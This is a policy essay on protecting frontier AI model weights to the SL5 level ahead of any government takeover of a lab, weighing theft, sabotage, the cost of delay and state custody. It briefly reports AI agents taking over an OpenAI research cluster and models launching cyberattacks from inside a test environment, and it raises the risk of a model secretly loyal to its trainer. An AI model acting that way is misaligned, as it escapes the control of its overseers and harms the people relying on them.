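Only 15 months separate December 2026 from March 2028. To fit a five-year programme into that time, AI would have to make more than three-quarters of the work almost instantaneous. That might be possible for software, but it seems very unlikely for a programme that includes construction, chip manufacturing and background checks. AI could, however, shorten the time needed to design the buildings and chips.

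The gain also depends on which work AI speeds up. If it cuts the software work in the earlier example from twelve months to three, the lab still finishes in June 2029 because it is waiting for the building. Using AI to check the design of a new chip would be more valuable in the slow case, where hardware determines the finish date. Each month saved on the chip brings the project forward by a month, until the building is again the slowest item.

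The same tools also bring the deadline closer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believe that help from AI is a large part of the reason. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on existing machines, so AI can speed it up more easily than a security programme that depends on builders, factories and government investigators. A lab that uses AI as eagerly for security as for research could therefore reach the automated researcher early but still reach SL5 late, only slightly sooner than it would have without AI.

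## The argument that hardening must come first

If an automated AI researcher arrives before SL5 does, a government that wants control of it must either take over an insecure lab or wait. The case for waiting has four premises:

1. A handover adds exposure, because more people, sites or attackers come into play.
2. Rival states have strong reasons to steal or sabotage what changes hands.
3. Nobody can reverse a theft, and it may defeat the purpose of the handover.
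4. Nobody can add the necessary security quickly afterwards.

The conclusion is that the lab and the receiver must both harden first.

Most of the material for this argument comes from two texts. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that American labs were about to give China the secrets of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with over 100 people, including special forces operators, former intelligence officers and lab researchers. Gladstone blacked out many passages, so readers can't check some of the report's most striking claims.

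Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a fifth, which is that waiting costs less than the risk it avoids.

### Fewer sites, but a bigger target

The first premise looks weakest for a joint project that ends with fewer sites than the separate labs have now. Suppose five sites each hold a valuable model, and each has a 10% chance of having it stolen in any two-year period. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single site with the same defences.

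The move itself adds some risk. If the five old sites and the new one all hold weights for a year, the chance of a theft in that year is about 27%, compared with 23% without the move. In each later year the chance is 5% instead of 23%, so the merger makes up for the extra risk within about three months of finishing.

This assumes that attackers try no harder than before. If the publicity and the deadline raised each site's yearly risk from 5% to 15% during the move, the chance of a theft in that year would be 62%. Attackers would also try harder to breach the merged site than any of the old ones, but it would still be an improvement if its two-year risk stayed below 41%. The first premise therefore depends more on how much harder attackers try than on the number of copies.

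The government can't keep a large project secret from state attackers. Everyone Gladstone asked, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that its power use would reveal it.

If a government moves a model to a hastily equipped new site, the hardware there may also be as compromised as in the labs' present data centres, which contain many of the same parts. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, the remote-management processors in servers. A former intelligence official told Gladstone that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to its final installation. No AI project could do that within a few years, but Gladstone doesn't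 treat this as a reason to give up.

### What rivals want and what they may already have

Several security specialists described to Gladstone a possibility worse than theft alone. When an American lab gets close to superintelligence, China copies what it needs, sabotages the lab in a way it can deny, and has its own companies finish the work. Some of the specialists, including former National Security Agency (NSA) officers, considered theft combined with sabotage the most likely outcome if nothing changed. They were talking about labs in private hands, so a handover would strengthen a motive that already exists.

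Sabotage can be cheap. A special forces operator who toured a data centre with Gladstone's team estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead thought it would take at least six months, and perhaps a year, to get the $2 billion facility running again. Such an attack can also lead to theft, because a project that loses its secure site must either stop work or move to a less secure one.

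Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, argues in her talk *Security* that the motive for sabotage would remain even if China's models were as good as America's. Once AI begins to automate AI research, progress could be so fast that a lab knocked out for a few weeks never catches up. She concludes that close rivals would then have more reason to attack each other's systems.

A more awkward objection to the second premise is that China may already have the weights, in which case waiting protects little. Several people have said something like this:

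- Gladstone calls all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. In an investigation that ended in early 2024, lab insiders told it that state attackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights.
- Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.
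- Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers it "entirely possible" that China is stealing weights and has more extensive access to frontier models than the US government does.
- The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was downloading the labs' research and code every night.

None of these four statements gives public proof that a state has stolen a frontier model. Coxon's figure is for the presence of spies, who may not have been able to copy any weights. Andreessen called his view an assumption. Gladstone's insiders were in a position to know, but they are anonymous. People in the same industry hear the same rumours, so the four statements are much weaker evidence than four independent reports would be. But most serious state attacks never become public, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that the claims are wrong. Foreign intelligence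 services probably have people inside the labs, but it is unclear whether they have the current weights.

There is weak evidence that China has not already stolen Claude's weights. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A lab that already had Claude's weights would have little need to do this. But China's intelligence services might have the weights and not share them with commercial labs.

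If the worst claims are true, delaying a handover would not protect the models China has already copied, and a government receiving only one of those could reasonably go ahead. But most handover proposals concern the models a lab will train next. If a spy moves to the new project along with the lab's staff, code and machines, China will get those models too. A government that believes a lab is penetrated therefore has a strong reason to look for the intruders before connecting the lab to its own systems.

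### What a theft would cost

How much a theft would damage a handover depends on what the handover is for. The government could still supervise risky training after someone had copied a model, but it could no longer be the only one with a dangerous capability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the United States might be able to control frontier AI through domestic rules alone, at least in the short term, if it has strong export controls on chips and very strong security for weights. Without that security, the government would be regulating one copy of a model while another ran abroad.

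The main objection to treating every theft as a disaster is that stolen weights lose value as models improve. If the American lead is nine months, the middle of Amodei's estimate, a rival that steals the newest model catches up on the day of the theft. If the rival can't learn from the weights how to build the next model, it then falls a month further behind every month. After nine months, its own programme has reached the level of the stolen model, and the gap is back to nine months. Stealing a model that is six months old would put the rival ahead of its own programme for only three months. Aschenbrenner accepts this for older systems, writing that stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe wouldn't do much for China.

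The calculation changes once a model can do AI research. Suppose such a model makes research s times as fast, and the rival would need L months to build one itself. By the time it succeeded, the owner would have made

s × L

months of progress at the old pace. With a fourfold speed-up and a nine-month gap, the owner would be 36 months ahead in those terms. If the rival steals the model on its first day, most of that lead never develops. The rival would still need chips, and with a third as many it could run only about a third as many copies.

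Aschenbrenner says this scenario worries him most. He wants a lead of one to two years so that the leading country can spend, for example, an extra six months on safety research at the most dangerous stage. He expects both sides to skip precautions if the lead is only one or two months. The third premise is therefore strongest for a model that can automate research, which is also the kind of model a government would most want to take over.

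Valuable ideas can leak without anyone stealing the weights. Researchers interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* generally believed that some individual insights could make a rival's training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Aschenbrenner thinks labs have to protect these ideas years before they need the same protection for weights. In June 2024, he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

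That period ended in mid-2026, and it is hard to say whether he was right. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and Amodei estimates that their lead is much shorter. Leaks could explain the difference, but so could distillation, published research or the skill of Chinese engineers, whom Gladstone calls world-class.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is a single measurement. In 1940, Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. The following year, the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, but a page or two describing Fermi's result could have corrected it.

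AI models now produce discoveries that may be worth stealing in themselves. On 2 December 2026, the NSA said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, and it called the discoveries a "significant threat". The companies had told the government privately, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. A US official told the Journal that the warning wasn't about the theoretical finding Anthropic had published two days earlier, but wouldn't say which companies were involved.

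In a joint statement with two other US government bodies, the NSA also said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders therefore don't know whether anyone could use the discoveries in practice. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might steal any code-breaking method a lab finds.

A weight enclave's bandwidth limit wouldn't stop a short description of such a method from getting out. The method would also keep its value longer than a stolen model, because a better model doesn't make it obsolete and it works until defenders replace the weak encryption. Officials in the United States and Britain aim to finish moving to stronger standards by the start of 2031, according to Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*. A thief might therefore have about four years to use a method stolen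 now, compared with nine months for the model in the earlier example. The new standards also won't protect old messages, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

If a handover sends data between sites, someone could record the encrypted traffic today and decrypt it in 2030. A model from 2026 would be nearly worthless by then, but staff records and the design of a secure site might still be useful.

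A government shouldn't declare a site ready for handover merely because the weights file is safe, since ideas and discoveries could still leak. Sceptics could argue that if they do, there is little point in delaying a handover to protect the weights, but a better response would be to protect the ideas too.

### Which protections can come later

Gladstone argues that the labs can't add security afterwards. It knew of several teams studying whether an existing data centre could reach the necessary standard, and their preliminary conclusion was that it could not. One expert who works with the labs told Gladstone that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Scher and Thiergart also list securing model weights among the measures that must start early.

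This is convincing for buildings and chips, but many protections don't take years, and some of the best examples come from the people who want hardening to come first. Gladstone says a few hundred thousand dollars would protect the $2 billion data centre against the cheap attack. Aschenbrenner thinks labs could quickly adopt the habits of secretive trading firms, whose employees could give away the company's whole advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely.

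The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked security projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The top three for cost-effectiveness were a shared library of security tools and guidance, specifications for realistic test attacks, and plans for responding to incidents, none of which requires a new building. The experts ranked a government strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage as the most important project. The US government could announce such a strategy before the labs had finished any shielded rooms, though a threat to retaliate is credible only if the government can work out who attacked.

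Even some hardware protections may not have to wait for a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that controls what an AI chip may do and destroys itself if someone tampers with it. They think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. That isn't quick, but it is faster than waiting to replace all the old chips with new ones.

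Quick measures mainly stop cheaper attacks. A foreign service with a billion dollars can get around better office habits, so quick measures can't replace SL5. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that labs didn't need maximum security immediately, because China wasn't yet making its maximum effort, and that they only had to improve faster than the attacks did. This is sensible as long as the threat grows gradually, but a handover could increase it within weeks, while a shielded building takes years to build. The fourth premise therefore holds only for the slow measures. A lab has little excuse for postponing the quick ones anyway.

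### The price of waiting

Postponing a handover still lets the lab train models while the new site is being built, and the government can supervise that work. Waiting has much greater drawbacks if nobody may train a stronger model until the security is ready. Wiblin comes close to proposing such a ban when he suggests that Congress could make companies fix the theft problem before they continue.

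Security also slows the research that continues. Thiergart wants SL5, but she thinks compartmentalising information, as secret government programmes do, would reduce AI labs' productivity too much. She also doubts leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Gladstone warns that falling behind China because of excessive security would be as bad as falling behind because of theft, and wants the government to support tools that make secure work less tedious.

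Aschenbrenner replies that keeping a lead while working at 90% speed is better than working at full speed and losing everything. That is true, but the choice is rarely so stark. A lab that works 10% more slowly for a year loses 1.2 months. If it has a lead of nine months and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the slowdown is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of a theft by more than

1.2 / 9 = 13 percentage points

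A six-month halt would have to cut the risk of theft by 67 percentage points to be worthwhile. A halt of more than nine months could never be worthwhile on this measure, because the lab would lose its whole lead by waiting. These figures leave out the other harms of a theft, such as a terrorist group getting the model, and they would change if the lead were about to grow. Still, they are a reason to harden the lab while research continues rather than stop everything until SL5 is ready.

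A lab that slows down alone to improve its security may also lose its lead to a less careful American competitor. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because each company gains by avoiding security measures that slow its work, even though the country would be better off if they all adopted them. A rule that applied to every American lab would remove this disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

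The downside of delay is hardest to dismiss when the government wants to take over a lab because it thinks the lab is unfit. Wiblin, for example, wants Congress to find out exactly what happened when a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. A government that thought a lab couldn't contain its own models would be reluctant to leave the lab in charge until 2029 or later.

Suppose that an early handover would add 15 percentage points to the chance of a theft, and that hardening would take two years. If a theft and an accident at the lab would be equally bad, waiting is the worse choice when the handover would prevent more than

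15 / 24 = 0.6 percentage points

of accident risk per month. If hardening took five years, the threshold would be 0.25 points. Nobody knows either risk this precisely, but people who disagree about waiting could at least say which of the numbers they dispute. They would also have to ask whether government officials would really prevent the accident. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists Gladstone spoke to, including some in government, doubted that it could run such a project well from day to day.

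The government might be able to avoid choosing between an unfit lab and an insecure new site by ordering the lab to stop running the dangerous model and store its weights offline. Weights stored offline are much easier to guard than weights in use on thousands of chips. This would give up whatever good the model could do, so a government that wanted to use the model might reject the option.

### A strong and a weak form

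The argument can lead to two rules. The strong form allows no handover until both the lab and the receiver have reached SL5. The weak form allows a handover if any added exposure is matched by added protection, so that the risk of theft or sabotage afterwards, including the risk from any extra effort by attackers, is no higher than it would have been without the handover.

| Handover | Strong form | Weak form |
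|---|---|---|
| Orders to a lab left in place | Wait for SL5 at the lab | Go ahead if the lab protects any new access for officials and replaces security staff it loses |
| A copy of a widely available model at a government site | Wait for SL5 at both sites | Go ahead if the new copy is so well protected that it adds almost no risk |
| A whole training programme moving to a joint project | Wait for SL5 at both ends | Raise security in line with the expected attacks, which probably means SL5 or close to it |

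Neither of the two main texts clearly supports the strong form of this argument. *America's Superintelligence Project* comes closest, saying that progress towards superintelligence should happen "only after we have secured it". But that condition applies to research rather than to the transfer of control, and Gladstone also wanted construction of a secure data centre to begin within months. The paper accepts that perfect security is impossible and that a project must balance security against speed. Aschenbrenner would have even less reason to make the government wait, because he thinks labs can't secure themselves against state attackers without the government.

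The strong form of the argument is simple, and a government under pressure can't easily argue its way around it. But it treats a regulatory order the same as the relocation of an entire lab. It would have kept o3 out of Los Alamos for years, even though a theft of that model would have done limited harm. It also has no exception for emergencies, when leaving a model where it is may be more dangerous than moving it.

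The weak form fits the four premises better, since each is about the danger that a handover adds. But it doesn't address whether the existing risk is acceptable. If a lab is at SL3 and attackers don't change their behaviour, a receiver at SL3 satisfies the rule as long as its copy replaces the lab's, and the model stays as easy for a state to steal as before. A government that wanted to make the model harder to steal would need a separate target.

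Officials could also evade the weak form by dividing a handover into small steps and calling the risk of each one negligible. Ten steps that each add a 2% chance of theft would together add about 18%. The rule therefore has to apply to the whole handover, with an estimate of the total risk before the first step.

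## Whether labs can reach the level without the state taking control

A rule that a lab must reach SL5 before the government takes control of it could be impossible to satisfy. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* models some of its requirements on government security and says that government involvement "may ultimately be necessary" where private methods fall short. Belfield thinks companies may need help from their country's intelligence agencies to become secure against a state. If only the state can supply the missing protection, and it protects only sites it controls, a lab cannot reach SL5 until the state has taken control of it.

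This problem disappears if the state can help protect a lab without controlling it. Governments already do something similar in other industries. In the United States, private contractors guard classified information under government rules, and nuclear plant operators must meet federal security standards. A lab at SL5 would need more help than most of these firms get, so it matters which powers a state can lend and how much influence it gains by doing so.

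### Powers that a lab could borrow

Threat intelligence is the easiest thing for the state to lend. For the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They describe how agencies could remove the sensitive sources from a secret report and send the rest, called a tearline, to the labs. If the report concerned a phishing campaign, each lab would search its systems and report back to a lead agency, even if it found nothing. The agency would then pass the combined results, without the labs' names, to the intelligence services.

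An industry expert complained to the RAND team that the government shares too much technical detail, which firms can often get themselves, and too few assessments that help executives make decisions. A lab's managers need to know whether a foreign state has made the lab a top priority, because that determines whether SL4 is enough. The government can tell a few cleared managers this without gaining any power over the lab, although those managers may not be able to explain to their colleagues why they want a shielded building.

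Tests by state-grade attackers would be at least as useful, since nobody has yet tried to break into a finished SL5 site. The US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network as a hostile state would, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

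A lab has good reason to hesitate before agreeing to these tests, because the testers would learn how to break in and their government might one day want to take the weights without permission. Mitch and colleagues also expect labs to worry that any weaknesses found will bring more government scrutiny. They suggest starting with exercises in which the testers work openly with the lab's own defenders. This builds trust, but it can't replace a surprise attack because defenders can prepare more easily when they know what is coming.

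The state can vet a lab's staff without employing them, as it already does for transport workers. Much counter-intelligence work consists of watching foreign services, which happens outside the lab. Mitch and colleagues suggest ranking threats to AI labs higher in the framework that sets priorities for US intelligence collection. ClearanceJobs, discussing the Intelligence Authorization Act, expects counter-intelligence measures to extend to AI labs and their research partners. Investigating a suspected spy on the staff is more intrusive, but the FBI can already investigate employees of private companies if it has the legal grounds.

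Armed protection is harder for a lab to provide alone. A company can hire guards, but RAND's list of attacks includes a military takeover, and no company can defend itself against an army. The state could defend a lab's building without owning it, though it would probably want a say in where the building goes and who can enter.

Secret technology may be the hardest thing for labs to get from the government. Nevo wants the government to license or release methods that protect hardware from tampering, and he acknowledges that it has kept some of them secret because they are sensitive. Foreign engineers could buy and study any protection built into thousands of commercial chips. Agencies might therefore agree to use their best methods only in government buildings.

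| Power | Can the state lend it? | What influence it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Yes, through cleared staff or tearlines | Chooses what the lab learns |
| Vetting | Yes, though clearances normally require citizenship | Can keep particular people out |
| Counter-intelligence | Mostly | Learns about employees and their contacts |
| State-grade testing | Yes, if the lab agrees | Learns how to break in |
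| Armed protection | Partly | Gains a presence at the site |
| Secret anti-tamper technology | Only if agencies release it | Can limit who uses it |

A lab that borrowed all six would still own its models and decide what to train. But it would depend heavily on a government that could withdraw its help during a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. It therefore looks possible for a lab to reach SL5 without the state taking control, though probably not without the state's help.

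### Whether companies would pay

The strongest economic case for more state involvement is that companies will never pay for SL5 by themselves. Nevo gives two reasons. First, a company bears only part of the harm when somebody compromises its model. If a foreign state plants a back door for use in a future war, for example, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, careful companies fall behind, which is the tragedy of the commons that Aschenbrenner describes.

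Suppose SL5 costs c and lowers the chance of a theft by p. If a theft would cost the lab L and everyone else H, the lab gains from paying when

c < p × L

and the country as a whole gains when

c < p × (L + H)

Suppose protection costs $20 billion and reduces the risk of a successful attack by 30 percentage points, and that a successful attack would cost the lab $40 billion and others $100 billion. The protection is then worth $12 billion to the lab and $42 billion to the country, so the lab won't buy it, although the country would be better off if it did. A subsidy of more than $8 billion would change the lab's decision, as would a law with a large enough penalty, and neither requires the government to own or run anything.

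It is also too strong to say that a lab would never pay for the protection without help. If the lab's own loss from a theft were $80 billion, the protection would be worth $24 billion to it, and it would pay. A company whose value depends on one model could easily lose that much, but only if the theft damaged its sales. If a foreign military used the weights in secret, the company might not lose any customers.

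Nevo supports his argument with the companies' own plans. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI promised no specific level for comparable dangers. OpenAI's more recent rating of about SL3 suggests it has done more than it promised. Going from SL3 to SL5 is much more expensive, however, and a company can justify stopping at SL3 because that level is meant to keep out the criminals its customers worry about.

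Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Financial Times, quoted in Gupta). A requirement would also remove the disadvantage that careful labs face against domestic rivals. But it wouldn't give labs the state's secret capabilities, so a government that imposed SL5 by law would also have to provide the help labs need to reach it.

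### Between private security and state control

In a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Nevo calls for a national sprint led by the White House's National Security Council and the White House science office. The government would fund research on safer software and hardware, map the supply chains, and perhaps stockpile critical components as it does oil. Nevo wants the country to have the tools for SL5 ready, without necessarily using them all at once. The SL5 Task Force has a similar aim and plans to propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

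Most of the sprint leaves the labs in charge. The exception is the full-scale secure data centres, which the government would own and partnerships with companies would operate, much like the national laboratories. A lab that moved its weights into one would still decide how to use them but would give up at least some custody of them. If these were the only SL5 sites in the country, the government could also decide whose models to admit.

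Such a site solves half of the original problem. The government doesn't need any power over a lab to build and test an empty data centre, and a site without weights has nothing to steal. Attackers could still tamper with the construction, but the government could check for tampering before any model arrived. The lab's old site would remain exposed until the lab trained a better model at the secure one.

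Contracts leave more of the decision with the lab, which could refuse if it didn't want the business. Mitch and colleagues outline a scheme in which a developer needs authorisation before federal agencies can use its models. Models that handle Secret or Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, and a lab that failed to fix problems could lose its authorisation. The lab would presumably pay for the work, then recover the money through its prices. A contract would also have to cover every copy of the weights, including those the lab keeps for its own research.

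The same study sketches legal duties under which Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to inspect labs, run its own attack tests and protect whistleblowers. The regulator could fine labs or suspend their operations. Labs would bear most of the cost. This is the only one of the four approaches compared that the study rates "high" for security. It gives the lowest rating to voluntary collaboration, in which the state offers help that labs may ignore. These ratings are judgments based on interviews and other industries, since nobody has tried any of the schemes on frontier labs. They are plausible, because a lab can decline a costly test under the voluntary approach.

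US policy in 2026 gives the state influence without these duties. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework in which the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* points out that the order rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and they choose those partners with the government. Because the designation depends on how good a model is at hacking, a lab could take part fully and still protect the model's weights poorly.

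The framework's details are hard to judge because the administration hadn't published it by mid-October, a delay Conner (2026) complained about in *The Many Open Questions*. He calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether it would stop labs from sharing models with foreign governments, which could make an allied project difficult. The government has also shown that it can act without taking over a lab. After the June export control order, two of the leading models stayed offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Such an order can cut off customers' access to a model, but it doesn't protect the weights from theft.

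Belfield's allied partnership goes furthest toward state control, because governments would share both control of training and its cost. He expects frontier training to need hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company can raise. Because control would pass to the partnership, a lab can't use it to reach SL5 before a handover. Belfield's domestic rules could be a way to do so, because they begin with companies reporting their security to the government and grow stricter over time. Companies that refused to comply might lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

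*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That principle could support several of these arrangements. A state can accept responsibility for protecting something without owning it, but someone will still have to decide who pays for the protection.

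| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Power the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo's national sprint | The White House and agencies; labs choose what to adopt | Mostly taxpayers | Ownership of the most secure sites |
| Contracts for federal or classified work | Agencies set terms that labs can refuse | Labs first, then probably the agencies as customers | Can withdraw authorisation |
| Legal duties | Congress and a regulator | Mostly labs | Can inspect, fine and suspend |
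| Belfield's allied partnership | Governments and companies, led by the United States | Governments and companies | Shared control of training |
| Principle of Feldman and colleagues | Washington | Still to settle | At least a say in each lab's security |

For a lab that stays private, a combination of legal duties and borrowed powers looks best, with public money for the parts that benefit everyone. Fist, Khan and colleagues offer two tests that help compare the options in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A policy shouldn't put more cautious labs at a disadvantage, and it shouldn't create an apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. Voluntary schemes do badly on the first test because a careful lab pays for security that its rivals can skip. Legal duties do better on that test, but they require inspectors and penalties that an administration could use against a lab it disliked.

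### Whether the state is a safer custodian

The US government's record doesn't support much confidence that it would guard model weights better than a company, though many plans for a government takeover assume that the state would. Hacking tools, like model weights, work for anyone who has the file. NSA hacking tools appeared on the internet in 2016 and 2017, and others soon used some of them in damaging attacks. In 2017 WikiLeaks also published a large collection of CIA material about that agency's own tools.

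Hackers have also stolen records about the government's own staff from the Office of Personnel Management, a theft that Lohn (2026) mentions in testimony to a US commission on China. The stolen records included security-clearance questionnaires, with details of applicants' relatives, finances and foreign contacts. If the government cleared a lab's engineers, it would hold the same details about them, and a foreign intelligence service that stole those details could use them to choose which engineers to bribe or threaten.

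These cases show that putting something in the hands of an intelligence agency doesn't bring it to SL5. By Nevo's account, no existing facility, including the government's, can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a leading state's top-priority operations. But the cases don't prove that companies are safer. Lohn also mentions the theft of data on about half of all Americans from Equifax, a private credit company. The public rarely hears about secrets that a government has successfully kept, and none of the stolen material was in anything like a weight enclave.

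A state project would therefore have to make most of the same security improvements as a lab. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Nevo says a "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 only if it faced a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. But competition with China is the main reason people give for wanting a Manhattan Project, so the project would probably need SL5.

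The government would bring guards, secrecy laws and secure networks, but some of the bodies it would rely on are weak. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Under Nevo's plan, it would help assess whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and perhaps run test sites for secure hardware. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A $20 billion data centre would cost 2,000 times CAISSI's annual budget.

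CAISSI wouldn't have to build the data centre, because Nevo gives that job to the defence or energy department. Its lack of leadership may be a bigger problem than its funding. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting head since. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and funding.

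Other agencies are also short of people. CISA lost some of its attack testers in early 2025, and military testing teams struggle to keep staff. Even fast-track federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). Government pay is far below what the labs offer, and outside experts on temporary appointments are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. A government body can also make the same kind of mistake as a lab. Leicht gives an example from Britain, where Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside the AI Security Institute's test environments.

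The shortages affect both state help and state control, but help needs fewer people. If five labs each had one eight-month test a year, the tests would take 40 team-months, which four teams could cover. Running the labs would require thousands of engineers the government doesn't have. It could keep the labs' own staff, but then security would still depend largely on the people who ran it before.

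### One protected project or several

Security might still be better if the government merged the labs into one project and concentrated its scarce specialists there. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought expects that, all else equal, a merged project would be harder to steal from because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money and better access to government protection.

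Besides making attackers try harder, merging the labs could lead them to attack sooner, leaving the project less time to prepare. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had together. Forethought concludes that the overall effect on theft is unclear. A merger seems more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China. The added difficulty of stealing them would stop some weaker thieves, but China has the resources to try harder and would have more reason to.

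It tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing projects give outsiders access to advanced AI and employ experts who can expose wrongdoing at other projects. With a single project, fewer independent people could discover, for instance, that a model was secretly loyal to the person who trained it. The government could set up checks on the project, but a powerful enough project might ignore them, whereas competition would be harder to remove.

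Forethought calls its paper a rough research note and is very uncertain about the conclusion. It says its view of security would be undermined most by a finding that the government could protect one project well enough but not several. It sees no reason in principle for this, but admits it has no special expertise. Judging by the number of testing teams, the government could probably help several labs. The cost of shielded sites, at tens of billions each, is a stronger argument for sharing, although separate labs could rent separate enclaves on one guarded campus.

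Leicht is less hopeful that the labs can stay independent. He expects the state to bring frontier AI under security control because the dangers are real, the labs depend on the state's goodwill, and officials want more certainty than companies can offer. Even at SL5, an honest lab could tell officials only that a model is unlikely to be stolen from its data centre, because SL5 is meant to give no more than a good chance of stopping most attacks. An official who insists on certainty could therefore always cite security as a reason for the state to take over.

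Leicht also warns that such control could last. A government with the best AI could use it to monitor rival developers and the use of advanced chips, which would make it harder for anyone else to catch up. He wants security arrangements that divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside organisations.

The powers a lab borrows from the state could be divided in the same way. The NSA could test a site, a civilian regulator could hold the results and decide what the lab must fix, and Congress could control the money. An independent evaluator could check that the testers hadn't kept a way in for themselves. At present this division would be lopsided, because the NSA has the skills and already decides which models are covered, while the civilian centre has a small budget and no permanent director. Unless the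 government first built up the civilian bodies, lending its powers to labs would leave most of the resulting influence with its intelligence agencies.

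## What must precede the announcement and what must precede the handover

A government that wants control of a lab eventually has to say so, and the announcement can make theft more likely even before the handover begins. It marks the lab as a target and may also give rival states a rough date after which its models will be harder to reach. A foreign intelligence service that has been saving a recruited employee or a secret software flaw then has little reason to wait.

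### Why a closing window invites an attack

Political scientists have long studied why states start wars to stop a rival from growing stronger. War damages both sides, so they should prefer a deal that gives each about what it would expect to get by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they may fail to reach one. A rising state can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can enforce the promise, so its rival may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. The rival may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime.

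In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia could have offered to restrain itself in the Balkans, but the offer would have been worthless because Russia would have pushed harder once it was stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. In a simple version of his model, fighting destroys a share d of whatever the two states are disputing, and waiting raises the rising state's chance of winning by Δ. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state does better by fighting now when

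Δ × (1 − d) > d

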